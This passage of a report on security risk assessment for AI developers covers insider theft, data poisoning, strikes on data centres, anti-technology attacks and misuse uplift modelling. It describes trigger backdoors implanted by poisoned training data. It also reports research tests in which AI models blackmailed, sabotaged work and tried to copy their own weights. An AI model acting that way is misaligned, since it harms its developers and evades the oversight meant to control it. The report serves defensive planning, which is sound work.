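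While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

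In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding had argued before the trial that the charge could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, writing that the law does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

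On 20 August, Judge Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. He applied in late 2023, months after uploading the files, so the application is weak evidence of what he intended when he first took them. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

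On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government can impose sanctions without meeting the standard of proof in a criminal trial, so the sanctions do not strengthen the espionage case.

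A developer can plan for a spy on much weaker evidence than a court would need. Even so, it should count the Ding case as a proven theft by an insider who wanted to start a company. Whoever stood to benefit, Ding exploited the same weakness. For about eleven months, he could move confidential files to a personal account on his employer's own cloud service.

### Sabotage of a model

An attacker can sabotage a model without entering the developer's network. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes text where the developer is likely to collect training data, and the model learns the behaviour hidden in it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish making a model perform worse from implanting behaviour that serves the attacker. Implanted behaviour might appear only when the model encounters a trigger phrase. For example, a coding model could write secure software until it recognised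 a government contractor's files, and then introduce flaws.

Banerjee and Aarne give a real example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic's researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If this holds for larger models, a bigger training set would give little protection, and the poisoned documents would be harder to find in it.

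Neither example involves a state. Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to invest in degrading AI models at the capability levels of the time, because countries have usually reserved sabotage for weapons programmes and critical infrastructure. They expected this to change as AI became central to both. That change is under way. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that armed forces use systems containing AI to identify and prioritise targets in live operations. A developer with military customers therefore has more reason to list sabotage as a threat than one without them, though there is little public evidence for estimating its likelihood.

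### Data centres as targets in a war

On 1 March 2026 drones damaged three commercial data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. AWS said drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. The Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

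AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline at the same time. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of those zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

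Iran also threatened AI sites directly. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on 3 April a Revolutionary Guard general published a video with satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. In March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had concluded that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology sites in four countries. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that such strikes suited Iran because they hurt America's Gulf allies, used up expensive air defences and imposed economic costs.

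These events justify listing attack by a state at war separately from state theft in a developer's threat list. The attacker wants to destroy a site and may have no interest in the model inside. Guards and fences would not stop such an attack. Its likelihood depends mostly on where the site is, whether that country or the developer's own might be drawn into a war, and who else uses the building. Even a developer with no military customers could lose its computers because another tenant serves the military.

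An attacker's beliefs about a building may matter more than its contents. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, told a reporter that the government keeps its sensitive work in US-only facilities, although contractors' data at the struck sites may have been affected. Iran still named the Bahrain site as a military target.

The obvious precaution is to keep a copy of essential data, including weights, in another region, because spreading copies across zones in one region was not enough in the Emirates. But an extra copy of the weights gives spies another target, so this protection against drones can make theft easier unless the second site is as secure as the first. The strikes are also weak evidence of danger far from the fighting. They are a reason to reassess a data centre in the Gulf before considering the risk of missiles hitting a London office.

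### Recruiting insiders, and hiring people who know how spies do it

A foreign service can place its own agent in a company or recruit someone who already works there. In the filing it made before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs at the company, and warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. The warning doesn't show that such pressure has occurred, because companies have legal reasons to disclose even risks that may never materialise. False identities don't prove spying either, since some applicants may only want the salary.

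Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes these disclosures and a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. Some of the appointments are public. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

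Unlike most engineers and ordinary security managers, former intelligence officers know how spy agencies find and cultivate sources. Hiring them shows that the companies take the threat seriously enough to pay for expertise, but not how often spies succeed. The same article mentions a listening device found in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, the data-analysis company. These facts alone don't establish who planted the device or whether the Russian is guilty.

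### Assessing a job instead of a person

Few employees could do serious damage, and managers are poor at guessing which of them might. NPSA's answer is a role-based security risk assessment, which rates the risk in a post whoever holds it. The developer then applies the same checks to everyone in that post, regardless of nationality or how much their manager likes them. For an engineer who maintains the software that runs a developer's newest model, the assessment could go like this:

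1. **Set out what the job gives access to.** The engineer can load the weights onto servers, change the software around them and read its logs. She may also be able to use a version of the model without its usual safety filters.
2. **List the harm that this access makes possible, by intent or by accident.** She could copy the weights, switch off a log that would reveal a theft, or use the unfiltered model to plan a cyber attack. She could also publish a password by mistake.
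3. **Consider who might want this and how they would approach her.** A foreign service might threaten her relatives, and a rival might offer her a job. A conference profile that describes her work would help either of them find her.
4. **Judge the likelihood and impact with existing measures in place.** The assessors ask whether she could copy the weights alone and how long it would take anyone to notice. If she could do it alone in a night, the post has a high rating even if she is entirely trustworthy.
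5. **Reduce the access, then add measures for what remains.** She may be able to do her job through a restricted interface without ever handling the complete file. For the remaining access, the developer could require a colleague's approval, check applicants more thoroughly, and give staff a confidential way to report threats.
6. **Record the residual risk and set a date to review it.** The assessors return when the model becomes more capable or the duties change, and when the engineer moves to another team they check that she has not kept her old permissions.

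In Ding's case, people doing this kind of assessment would have asked whether a software engineer needed so much material on chips and supercomputers, and whether he could send it to a personal account. They would not have needed to predict that he would found a company in China.

### Should the programme cover AI agents?

AI developers increasingly give their own models access that only staff used to have. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, may read the company's code, change it and run experiments. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such models as insider risks. Their paper is about government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning also applies to developers. Official US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and harm, but not malice, so an AI agent can meet them. Yet most of the US policies on insider risk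 refer to "a person" or "personnel", so nobody may be responsible for watching the agents.

In research tests, AI models have leaked information, used blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models do not necessarily behave this way in ordinary use, although they cite occasional anomalies there too. That uncertainty affects how likely the threat should be rated more than whether the assessment should include AI agents. A developer can restrict a model's access without first proving that it would misbehave, just as it restricts an engineer's access without first proving her disloyal.

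A more serious objection is that insider programmes are designed for people. They check an applicant's past, look for debts and grievances, and rely on the fear of dismissal or prison. None of this works on software. A developer may also run thousands of copies of one model with the same flaw, so they could all fail together in a way that a thousand engineers would not. Pistillo and colleagues overstate their case in calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Their own recommendations are largely technical. They propose testing the model in realistic conditions, monitoring it continuously, and limiting what it can do if monitoring fails.

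*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes a better approach, assessing human insiders and misbehaving models separately but considering means, motive and opportunity for both. Evidence about staff motives comes from vetting and records of security violations, while evidence about a model's motives comes from tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, logs of past misconduct and research into its internal workings. Opportunity is much the same for both because it depends on permissions and monitoring. One team can therefore review the access of engineers and agents together, while specialists test the models' behaviour.

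The two threats can also combine. Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model gives a malicious employee a powerful tool. Such an employee could have an agent copy files she would not dare copy herself. Each agent needs its own account, with no more access than its task requires, and a log of who set it to work. Without that log, investigators might not be able to tell whether the agent misbehaved or followed an employee's instructions.

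## How serious is the threat from terrorists, violent extremists and local opponents?

Terrorists and violent opponents more often want to stop a developer's work, frighten its staff or draw attention to a cause than to take something it has, which is the usual aim of spies and dishonest employees. They may therefore attack an office that holds no model weights. Since late 2025, attackers have firebombed the home of one AI company's chief executive and set fire to a data-centre site and to power cables. These attacks are still rare, and most have damaged property without hurting anyone. Protest is far more common, and a developer that confuses it with violence will misjudge both. Terrorists who ask a chatbot for help with an attack elsewhere are a separate problem.

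### Attacks since November 2025

Most of the cases in this table come from Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026). The Arizona bombing case comes from Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026).

| Date | Place | What happened | Harm | Legal status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre | Property damage | An anarchist cell claimed it; Lubrano mentions no arrest |
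| January 2026 | Berlin | Sabotage of power cables | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The anarchist network Vulkangruppe claimed it; Lubrano mentions no arrest |
| 3 April 2026 | Rome | Alleged preparation of terrorist acts | None | Police arrested a man of 26 |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | 13 shots into a city councillor's home | No injuries | No suspect identified by May |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy, and near Bourges, France | Incendiary devices at a university's new technology centre and at electrical sites | Power cut at arms factories near Bourges | Anarchist cells claimed both |
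| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, then a threat to OpenAI's headquarters | Burned gate, no injuries | State and federal charges; the accused pleaded not guilty in state court |
| 21 June 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | Bomb at a substation that supplies a data centre | Nearly $148,000 of damage; severe burns to the accused | Indicted; trial planned for March 2027 |

The attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home is the clearest case of violence against an AI developer. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence. Newsday (2026) reported that an exterior gate caught fire. Prosecutors say he also told guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that he was carrying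 a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives.

Local prosecutors charged the suspect in the Altman attack with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack*, 2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. That month a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also considered whether he had help and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

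Whatever the court decides about his intent, the bottle could have killed someone if it had landed a few metres further on. Police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters within hours of the fire, which shows why guards at every office need a warning and a description of the suspect straight after an attack on an executive's home.

Somebody fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he was inside, and left a note that read "No Data Centers", according to the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) by ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world. Gibson did not work for an AI company, so a developer that looks only at its own staff and buildings would miss this kind of harm, even though the dispute is about a data centre that an AI company might use.

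The Mesa case is harder to classify. Prosecutors say a man broke into a fenced substation and put a bomb on a circuit breaker. Focal News reports no motive. The man may have been angry about the data centre or the electricity company, or had some other reason. An assessor can count the incident as an attack on a data centre's power supply, but not yet as an attack on AI.

Other attacks on infrastructure need the same caution, because counting every fire at a technology site as hostility to AI would produce an alarming but largely meaningless total. In September, German police arrested a suspect over a series of attacks on power distribution, ABC News reported in *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). The same month, an arson attack hit a station in Poland that serves the Starlink satellite network. DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last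 month's arson attack* describes the investigation.

### Is there a movement behind the attacks?

Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, thinks many of these incidents are part of a broader phenomenon called anti-technology extremism. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes it as the belief that technology threatens people's material security, their sense of what it is to be human, and their survival. The ultimate goal is to eradicate technology. These ideas have spread among some anarchists on the far left, eco-fascists on the far right, and eco-extremists, who attack technology in the name of nature.

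These groups target AI because they see it as a symbol of what they oppose. The cell that claimed the Meudon fire accused Equinix of helping to build AI for surveillance and for weapons used in Gaza. The Vulkangruppe said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the data centres that use so much power. The group has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

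Lubrano finds that when anti-technology extremists attack people, they hope to inspire imitators, an old anarchist idea called "propaganda of the deed". Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. In 2011 an eco-extremist network killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, and in 2012 Italian anarchists wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company. Smaller plots have often involved parcel bombs sent to research institutes. A developer that protects only its chief executive therefore leaves out researchers, whom extremists have attacked before.

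Extremists attack infrastructure in the hope of bringing down a system they believe depends on it, and they often cut power to many people they weren't targeting. In 2022, saboteurs near Grenoble targeted two companies in the chip industry and also cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, arsonists cut power to about 160,000 homes and said they also wanted to hit nearby technology factories. A developer should therefore record "someone attacks our building" and "an attack somewhere else cuts our power" as separate events. The second may well be more likely, and generators help with it far more than guards do.

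Lone individuals and small cells carried out most of the recent attacks, and they have converged on similar targets without central direction. Lubrano argues that the attacks do not form a coordinated international campaign. Police cannot stop attacks like these by watching one organisation, and a developer may get no warning.

The theory fits some of the cases better than others. The Meudon and Berlin attackers published statements that clearly place them in an anarchist tradition. The man accused of attacking Altman reportedly carried a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI, but someone can fear that AI will end humanity without wanting to abolish other technologies. Whoever shot at Gibson's house may only have wanted to stop one building project. Lubrano accepts that both American cases may involve people with no ties to a particular ideology or network. If so, a developer that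 watched only extremist groups would have missed the two April attacks that came closest to killing someone.

Lubrano also concludes that the violence is escalating, but notes that there is no complete database of anti-technology attacks. Researchers often classify them more broadly, as left-wing or environmentalist violence for example. This makes it difficult to distinguish a real rise from greater attention since the attack on Altman. The violence could also be underestimated, because low-level sabotage often goes unreported. One of the most active eco-extremist networks, which has claimed 48 attacks in Latin America and elsewhere, appears to have become less active in recent years.

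Lubrano expects sabotage to continue at a steady level, with a risk that high-profile attacks will inspire others. One reason is an "accountability gap". When an automated system harms someone, for example by rejecting a job application, it is hard to say who made the decision. Anger may then turn towards people and buildings that are easy to find, such as a chief executive or a data centre. This is plausible, but the recent cases offer little evidence either way, because the manifesto in the Altman case reportedly concerned AI's dangers to humanity and the European statements were about war, surveillance and energy.

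*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with how and why earlier terrorist causes emerged. The comparison is useful because a lasting movement would pose a different risk from isolated attackers. If attackers remain isolated, each arrest removes one of very few dangerous people, but a movement could replace anyone arrested, teach new attackers and choose targets over many years.

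Terrorists with no interest in AI can also hurt a developer's staff. According to Europol figures that Lubrano cites, left-wing and anarchist terrorists accounted for 36 per cent of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but down from 46 per cent in 2023. Most of their attacks damage property, whereas jihadist and far-right terrorists kill more people. A developer in a busy city centre might therefore face its greatest risk of mass casualties from an unrelated attack on the street outside.

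### Protest, trespass, harassment and burglary

British law separates terrorism from other crime mainly by purpose. Serious violence or serious damage to property counts as terrorism if it is meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, and is done for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A burglar's theft of laptops from an AI company does not meet that definition, nor does a dismissed employee's threat against a former manager out of personal anger.

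Some cases are hard to classify as either terrorism or local opposition. The Indianapolis shooting grew out of a local dispute, but firing at an elected official's home over a planning decision looks like an attempt to influence government by force. For the risk register, the legal label matters less than what might happen next, because someone prepared to shoot into a house is a danger to life whatever the charge.

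Protests are much more common than attacks. ACLED recorded close to 75 demonstrations against data-centre construction in the United States in the first four months of 2026, over 40 per cent of them in April. In the same period it described one violent attack connected with data centres, the shooting in Indianapolis. These counts can't be used to estimate how often protest leads to violence, because nobody has identified the gunman and he or she may never have attended a protest.

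Opponents have also had considerable success by legal means. Legislators across the country have introduced hundreds of bills to restrict data centres or cut their subsidies. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four councillors who were up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. Maine would have become the first state to suspend data-centre construction if its governor had not vetoed the bill. Legal opposition may be expensive for a developer, but it is a business risk and belongs in a different risk register from violent attacks such as firebombings.

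Arrest figures are a poor measure of danger. Between January and early August 2026, at least 37 people were arrested at American data-centre protests (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*), but most had behaved peacefully and broken only minor rules. Treating each arrest as a security incident would greatly overstate the threat.

For the city office used as an example earlier, the staff might sort local threats by what the person wants:

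- **Protesters** want the company or the public to hear them. They may block the entrance for an afternoon, and the main risks are delay and a confrontation with guards.
- **Trespassers** want to get inside, perhaps to film or to occupy a room. They may do no damage, but they can photograph a screen or show others an unguarded way in.
- **People who harass staff** want to frighten or punish somebody. They may follow an employee home or publish an address, which a more violent person could then use.
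- **Burglars** want things they can sell. They may take a laptop for its resale value without knowing that it holds confidential research.

Most offices will experience some local threats long before they experience terrorism. The likelihood of local threats is also easier to estimate, because a company can check its own incident log and ask its neighbours about break-ins. The categories can overlap. If somebody who used to shout outside the office starts photographing a researcher's car, the assessor should rate the new behaviour rather than continue to treat it as protest.

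Lubrano warns against treating critics of AI as extremists, partly because doing so could confirm extremists' claims that technology companies exist to control people. Official reports on "anti-tech extremism" have already caused disputes about where to draw the line between the two. Monitoring every objector also leaves a security team less time for the few people who make threats, and residents who distrust the company are less likely to report threats they hear.

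### How likely is an attack on one site?

An assessor can estimate a likelihood even from a few incidents. Suppose the event is "someone attacks an American data centre, or its power supply, with fire or explosives". The basic calculation is:

*Yearly rate = number of attacks ÷ (number of sites × number of years)*

The bombing in Mesa is the only such attack among the cases above. ACLED puts the number of operating American data centres at more than 4,000, which gives about 3,700 site-years over the eleven months to the end of November 2026. With one attack in that period, the estimated chance of such an attack on an average site is about 1 in 3,700 a year.

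Where one event was observed, chance could easily have produced none or three. The ranges below show the underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the number observed, at the usual 95 per cent level. The last row supposes that an assessor treats ten AI companies as comparable and counts one attack among them in three years, the firebombing of Altman's home.

| What the assessor counts | Attacks | Exposure | Estimated chance a year | 95% range |
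|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US data centres or their power, with a known anti-AI motive | 0 | 3,700 site-years | No central estimate | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| The same attacks, whatever the motive | 1 | 3,700 site-years | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 145,000 to 1 in 660 |
| Attacks on a leading AI company's people or buildings | 1 | 30 company-years | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6 |

The estimate depends most on what a developer compares itself with. A well-known developer gets an estimate about a hundred times lower if it compares itself with all data centres than if it compares itself with other leading AI companies. Leading AI companies are the better comparison for a famous company, because millions of people know the names of OpenAI and its chief executive, while most data centres are anonymous buildings that few people could connect with AI. However, the estimate based on leading AI companies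 depends heavily on a single attack, and it would halve if the assessor counted 20 companies as comparable.

Even these wide ranges are probably too narrow. The calculation assumes that every attack becomes public and that attacks happen independently at a steady rate. Unreported sabotage would raise the true figure. The attacks in Indianapolis, Pisa, Bourges and San Francisco all took place within five days in April. This may be coincidence, but copycat attacks would produce the same pattern. If attackers are copying one another, the risk is higher than average just after a widely reported attack and lower at other times.

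A company with many sites is also more likely to suffer an attack than any one of its sites. If a developer rents space in 50 average data centres, each with a 1 in 3,700 chance of being attacked in a given year, the chance that at least one is attacked that year is about 1 in 75. The head of security, who is responsible for all 50, should use the higher figure, while the manager of one site should use the lower one.

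The assessor then adjusts the estimate for the specific site. A company name on the front of the building, a bitter planning dispute, an executive's published home address or a single unguarded substation would each justify a higher estimate, but there are no data on how much higher. For the developer's city office, a defensible entry might be "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 a year, low confidence", with the reasons written beside it.

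Company leaders can still make some decisions with a range that wide. Screening the post, fitting a letterbox designed to contain a fire and teaching receptionists how to report a threat are cheap enough to be worthwhile at either end of the range. Moving the whole company to a guarded campus might be reasonable only near the top, so leaders would want better evidence before paying for it.

### When a state pays the attackers

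A developer that lists hostile states and terrorists separately may overlook terrorists backed by a state. On 10 November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against two more alleged members of a network linked to Iran, and new charges against a man already in custody. The US Department of Justice's *Three Iranian-Backed Operatives Indicted For Their Roles In Nearly 20 Terrorist Attacks* (2026) describes attacks and attempted attacks in Europe and the United States. Jewish communities were the main targets, according to Scripps News' *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (2026), but the men also allegedly plotted against a British air base.

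Mohammad al-Saadi, the man in custody, allegedly worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard and for Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi militia. The Revolutionary Guard is part of Iran's armed forces, and the United States also lists it as a foreign terrorist organisation. The Guard said it had targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, and one of its generals threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

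The alleged European attacks needed far less equipment than a drone strike. According to the US Department of Justice's *Dual Iranian-Iraqi National Indicted For Providing Material Support To Terrorist Organizations*, al-Saadi helped plan about 18 of them, and a supposedly new terrorist group, acting as a front for the real organisers, claimed responsibility. Prosecutors say that during an attack on a London synagogue, a man on a video call told the attacker when to light and throw each device. They also say that al-Saadi phoned a contact in the United States to ask for someone who could attack by "burning" or any other means that person could manage.

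The plot against the air base, RAF Fairford, allegedly worked in a similar way. One of the newly charged men was in Iran and paid contacts in Britain to obtain vans and barrels of fuel, according to Ya Libnan's *3 charged with Iranian linked terror plots in U.S. and Europe* (2026). Al-Saadi allegedly sent coded messages from jail. British police arrested five men near the base in September. Iran denied any involvement, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

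The alleged targets also included ordinary company offices. Al-Saadi is accused of firebombing a Bank of New York Mellon building in Amsterdam and trying to set off explosives at a Bank of America building in Paris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iraqi militia leader accused of leading at least 18 attacks abroad* (2026). Prosecutors' detailed statement in May did not mention an attack on an AI developer. But if the allegations are true, people acting for Iran were willing to attack American businesses in European cities. Iran has also separately threatened an American AI company by name, so an American developer with a London office has good reason to consider the two together.

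This kind of attacker is easy to underrate. He may have little capability, but his sponsor can pay for another attempt if the first fails. He may also have no views about AI and no history of angry posts, so a search for anti-technology extremists would not find him. The best warning may be an event abroad, such as a new round of air strikes or an official threat against American companies. The estimates in the table above do not account for this kind of attacker, because they come from American data centres and a handful of AI companies.

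The measures that protect the office from a fire are mostly the same whoever starts it, so the register can have one entry for an office fire, with the lone extremist, the angry neighbour and the hired arsonist listed beneath it. Each needs its own likelihood estimate and warning signs. Entering the same hired arsonist under both "terrorism" and "hostile states" would count one risk twice.

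## How is the risk assessed when the attacker is a user of the model?

When a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with an attack, the asset at risk is the public, and the developer has to estimate how much the model adds to what the attacker could do without it. Researchers call this addition uplift. Attackers can already get help from manuals, search engines and friends, so a model that only repeats what a library book explains provides little uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming.

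### From an attacker to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate uplift. The assessor first names the actor, because a lone person, a terrorist group and a state weapons programme start with different skills and resources. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues combine RAND's five grades of actor with lists of targets and types of attack, which gives 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and keep a small representative set.

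Each remaining combination becomes a threat scenario, a described chain of events from the attacker's first step to the harm. The assessor splits the chain into stages and estimates the chance of passing each one, assuming that the attacker has passed the stages before it. If the attacker has to pass every stage, the calculation is:

*Chance that an attempt succeeds = chance of passing stage 1 × stage 2 × … × the last stage*

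*Expected harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The assessor assesses the risk twice, once without the model and once with it, and the difference is the uplift. The table shows an example for an unspecified attack by small groups with little training. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
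| Attempts a year, by all groups | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of making a workable plan | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of obtaining what the plan needs | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of getting it to work | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of carrying it out before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | **0.5%** | **3%** |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10 | 12 |
| **Expected deaths a year** | **1** | **10.8** |

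The uplift is 9.8 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 10 per cent to about 60 per cent. Each row changes by at most a factor of three, but the changes multiply. A developer that tested only how well the model writes plans would miss most of the increase.

The developer can also use the table to choose safeguards. If it stopped the model from helping groups get the attack to work, their chance of doing so would return to 10 per cent and expected deaths would fall to 3.6 a year. Blocking help with planning instead would leave expected deaths at about 6.8 a year.

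A state programme would need its own table. Its specialists might already have a 90 per cent chance of getting the attack to work, so the model could add at most ten percentage points at that stage. But novices do not always gain most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack and finds that AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more.

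The result depends heavily on what "without the model" means. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with those that rivals already offer, which would make the uplift look much smaller. That comparison helps to decide whether withholding one model would achieve anything, but it can hide a growing danger. If ten releases in a row each raised the expected harm by 10 per cent, every developer could call its own contribution minor while the expected harm rose to 2.6 times its original level.

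The baseline risk from attackers who don't use AI is also becoming harder to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, predicts that attackers will use AI in so many unnoticed ways that records of unaided attacks will become scarce. Assessors may then have to rely on uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model.

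### What the method borrows from other industries

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published in December 2025 by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, makes the general case for this approach. AI companies mostly test what their models can do and add safeguards when a score passes a limit. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and what defences they meet. They propose that developers combine scenarios, which help them avoid missing ways harm could happen, with estimates of likelihood and harm, which help them choose between the scenarios.

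Most of the tools for assessing this risk come from nuclear power. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study combined two kinds of diagram to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Four years later, a sequence of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The older methods had struggled to predict sequences of this kind.

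Touzet and colleagues also looked at aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines, and found that all five industries combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks estimate their probable losses but must also pass stress tests based on a severe recession or market crash. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest, requiring measurements and test results to certify a submarine and rejecting probability estimates because nobody can verify them.

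Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both, and that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. Developers cannot currently guarantee this, because nobody can explain how a large AI model produces its answers in the way engineers can calculate how a hull behaves under pressure. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, developers have only the probabilistic methods these industries use, and the navy's objection to unverifiable estimates fully applies to them.

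### Meta's published scenarios

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is an example of a developer publishing its threat scenarios. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and looks for chains of events that could lead to them. It considers both state and non-state attackers and separates those with high skill from those with low skill. Its chemical and biological scenarios are divided like this:

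| Attackers | What the model might help them do |
|---|---|
| Small cells with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex scientific work, or make a low-impact attack more harmful |
| Well-resourced groups with high skill | Produce a known high-impact weapon, or turn a weaker one into its equal |
| Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | Develop a new biological weapon faster |

The division affects what Meta has to test. For a low-skilled cell, one important model ability is explaining technical material to non-experts. Highly skilled groups do not need that help, so the tests for them have to cover specialist work. The published scenarios do not label any attacker as a state, and a "well-resourced group" could be a government laboratory or a rich terrorist organisation. A developer using the same categories would still need to separate the two when estimating the number of attempts,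 because they have different reasons to attack or hold back.

Meta counts an outcome as a catastrophic risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not achieve it at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. The outcome must also be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards to find the upper limit of the risk.

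The framework does not quantify uplift. Meta rates a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, and then requires safeguards before release. In the invented example, the model raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and careful readers could disagree about whether that is substantial. Jackson and colleagues argue that a similar phrase, "meaningful uplift", identifies the right concern but does not make consistent enforcement possible. Meta also withholds the detailed stages of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security. This is reasonable, since a full list might help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the tests cover the stages that matter.

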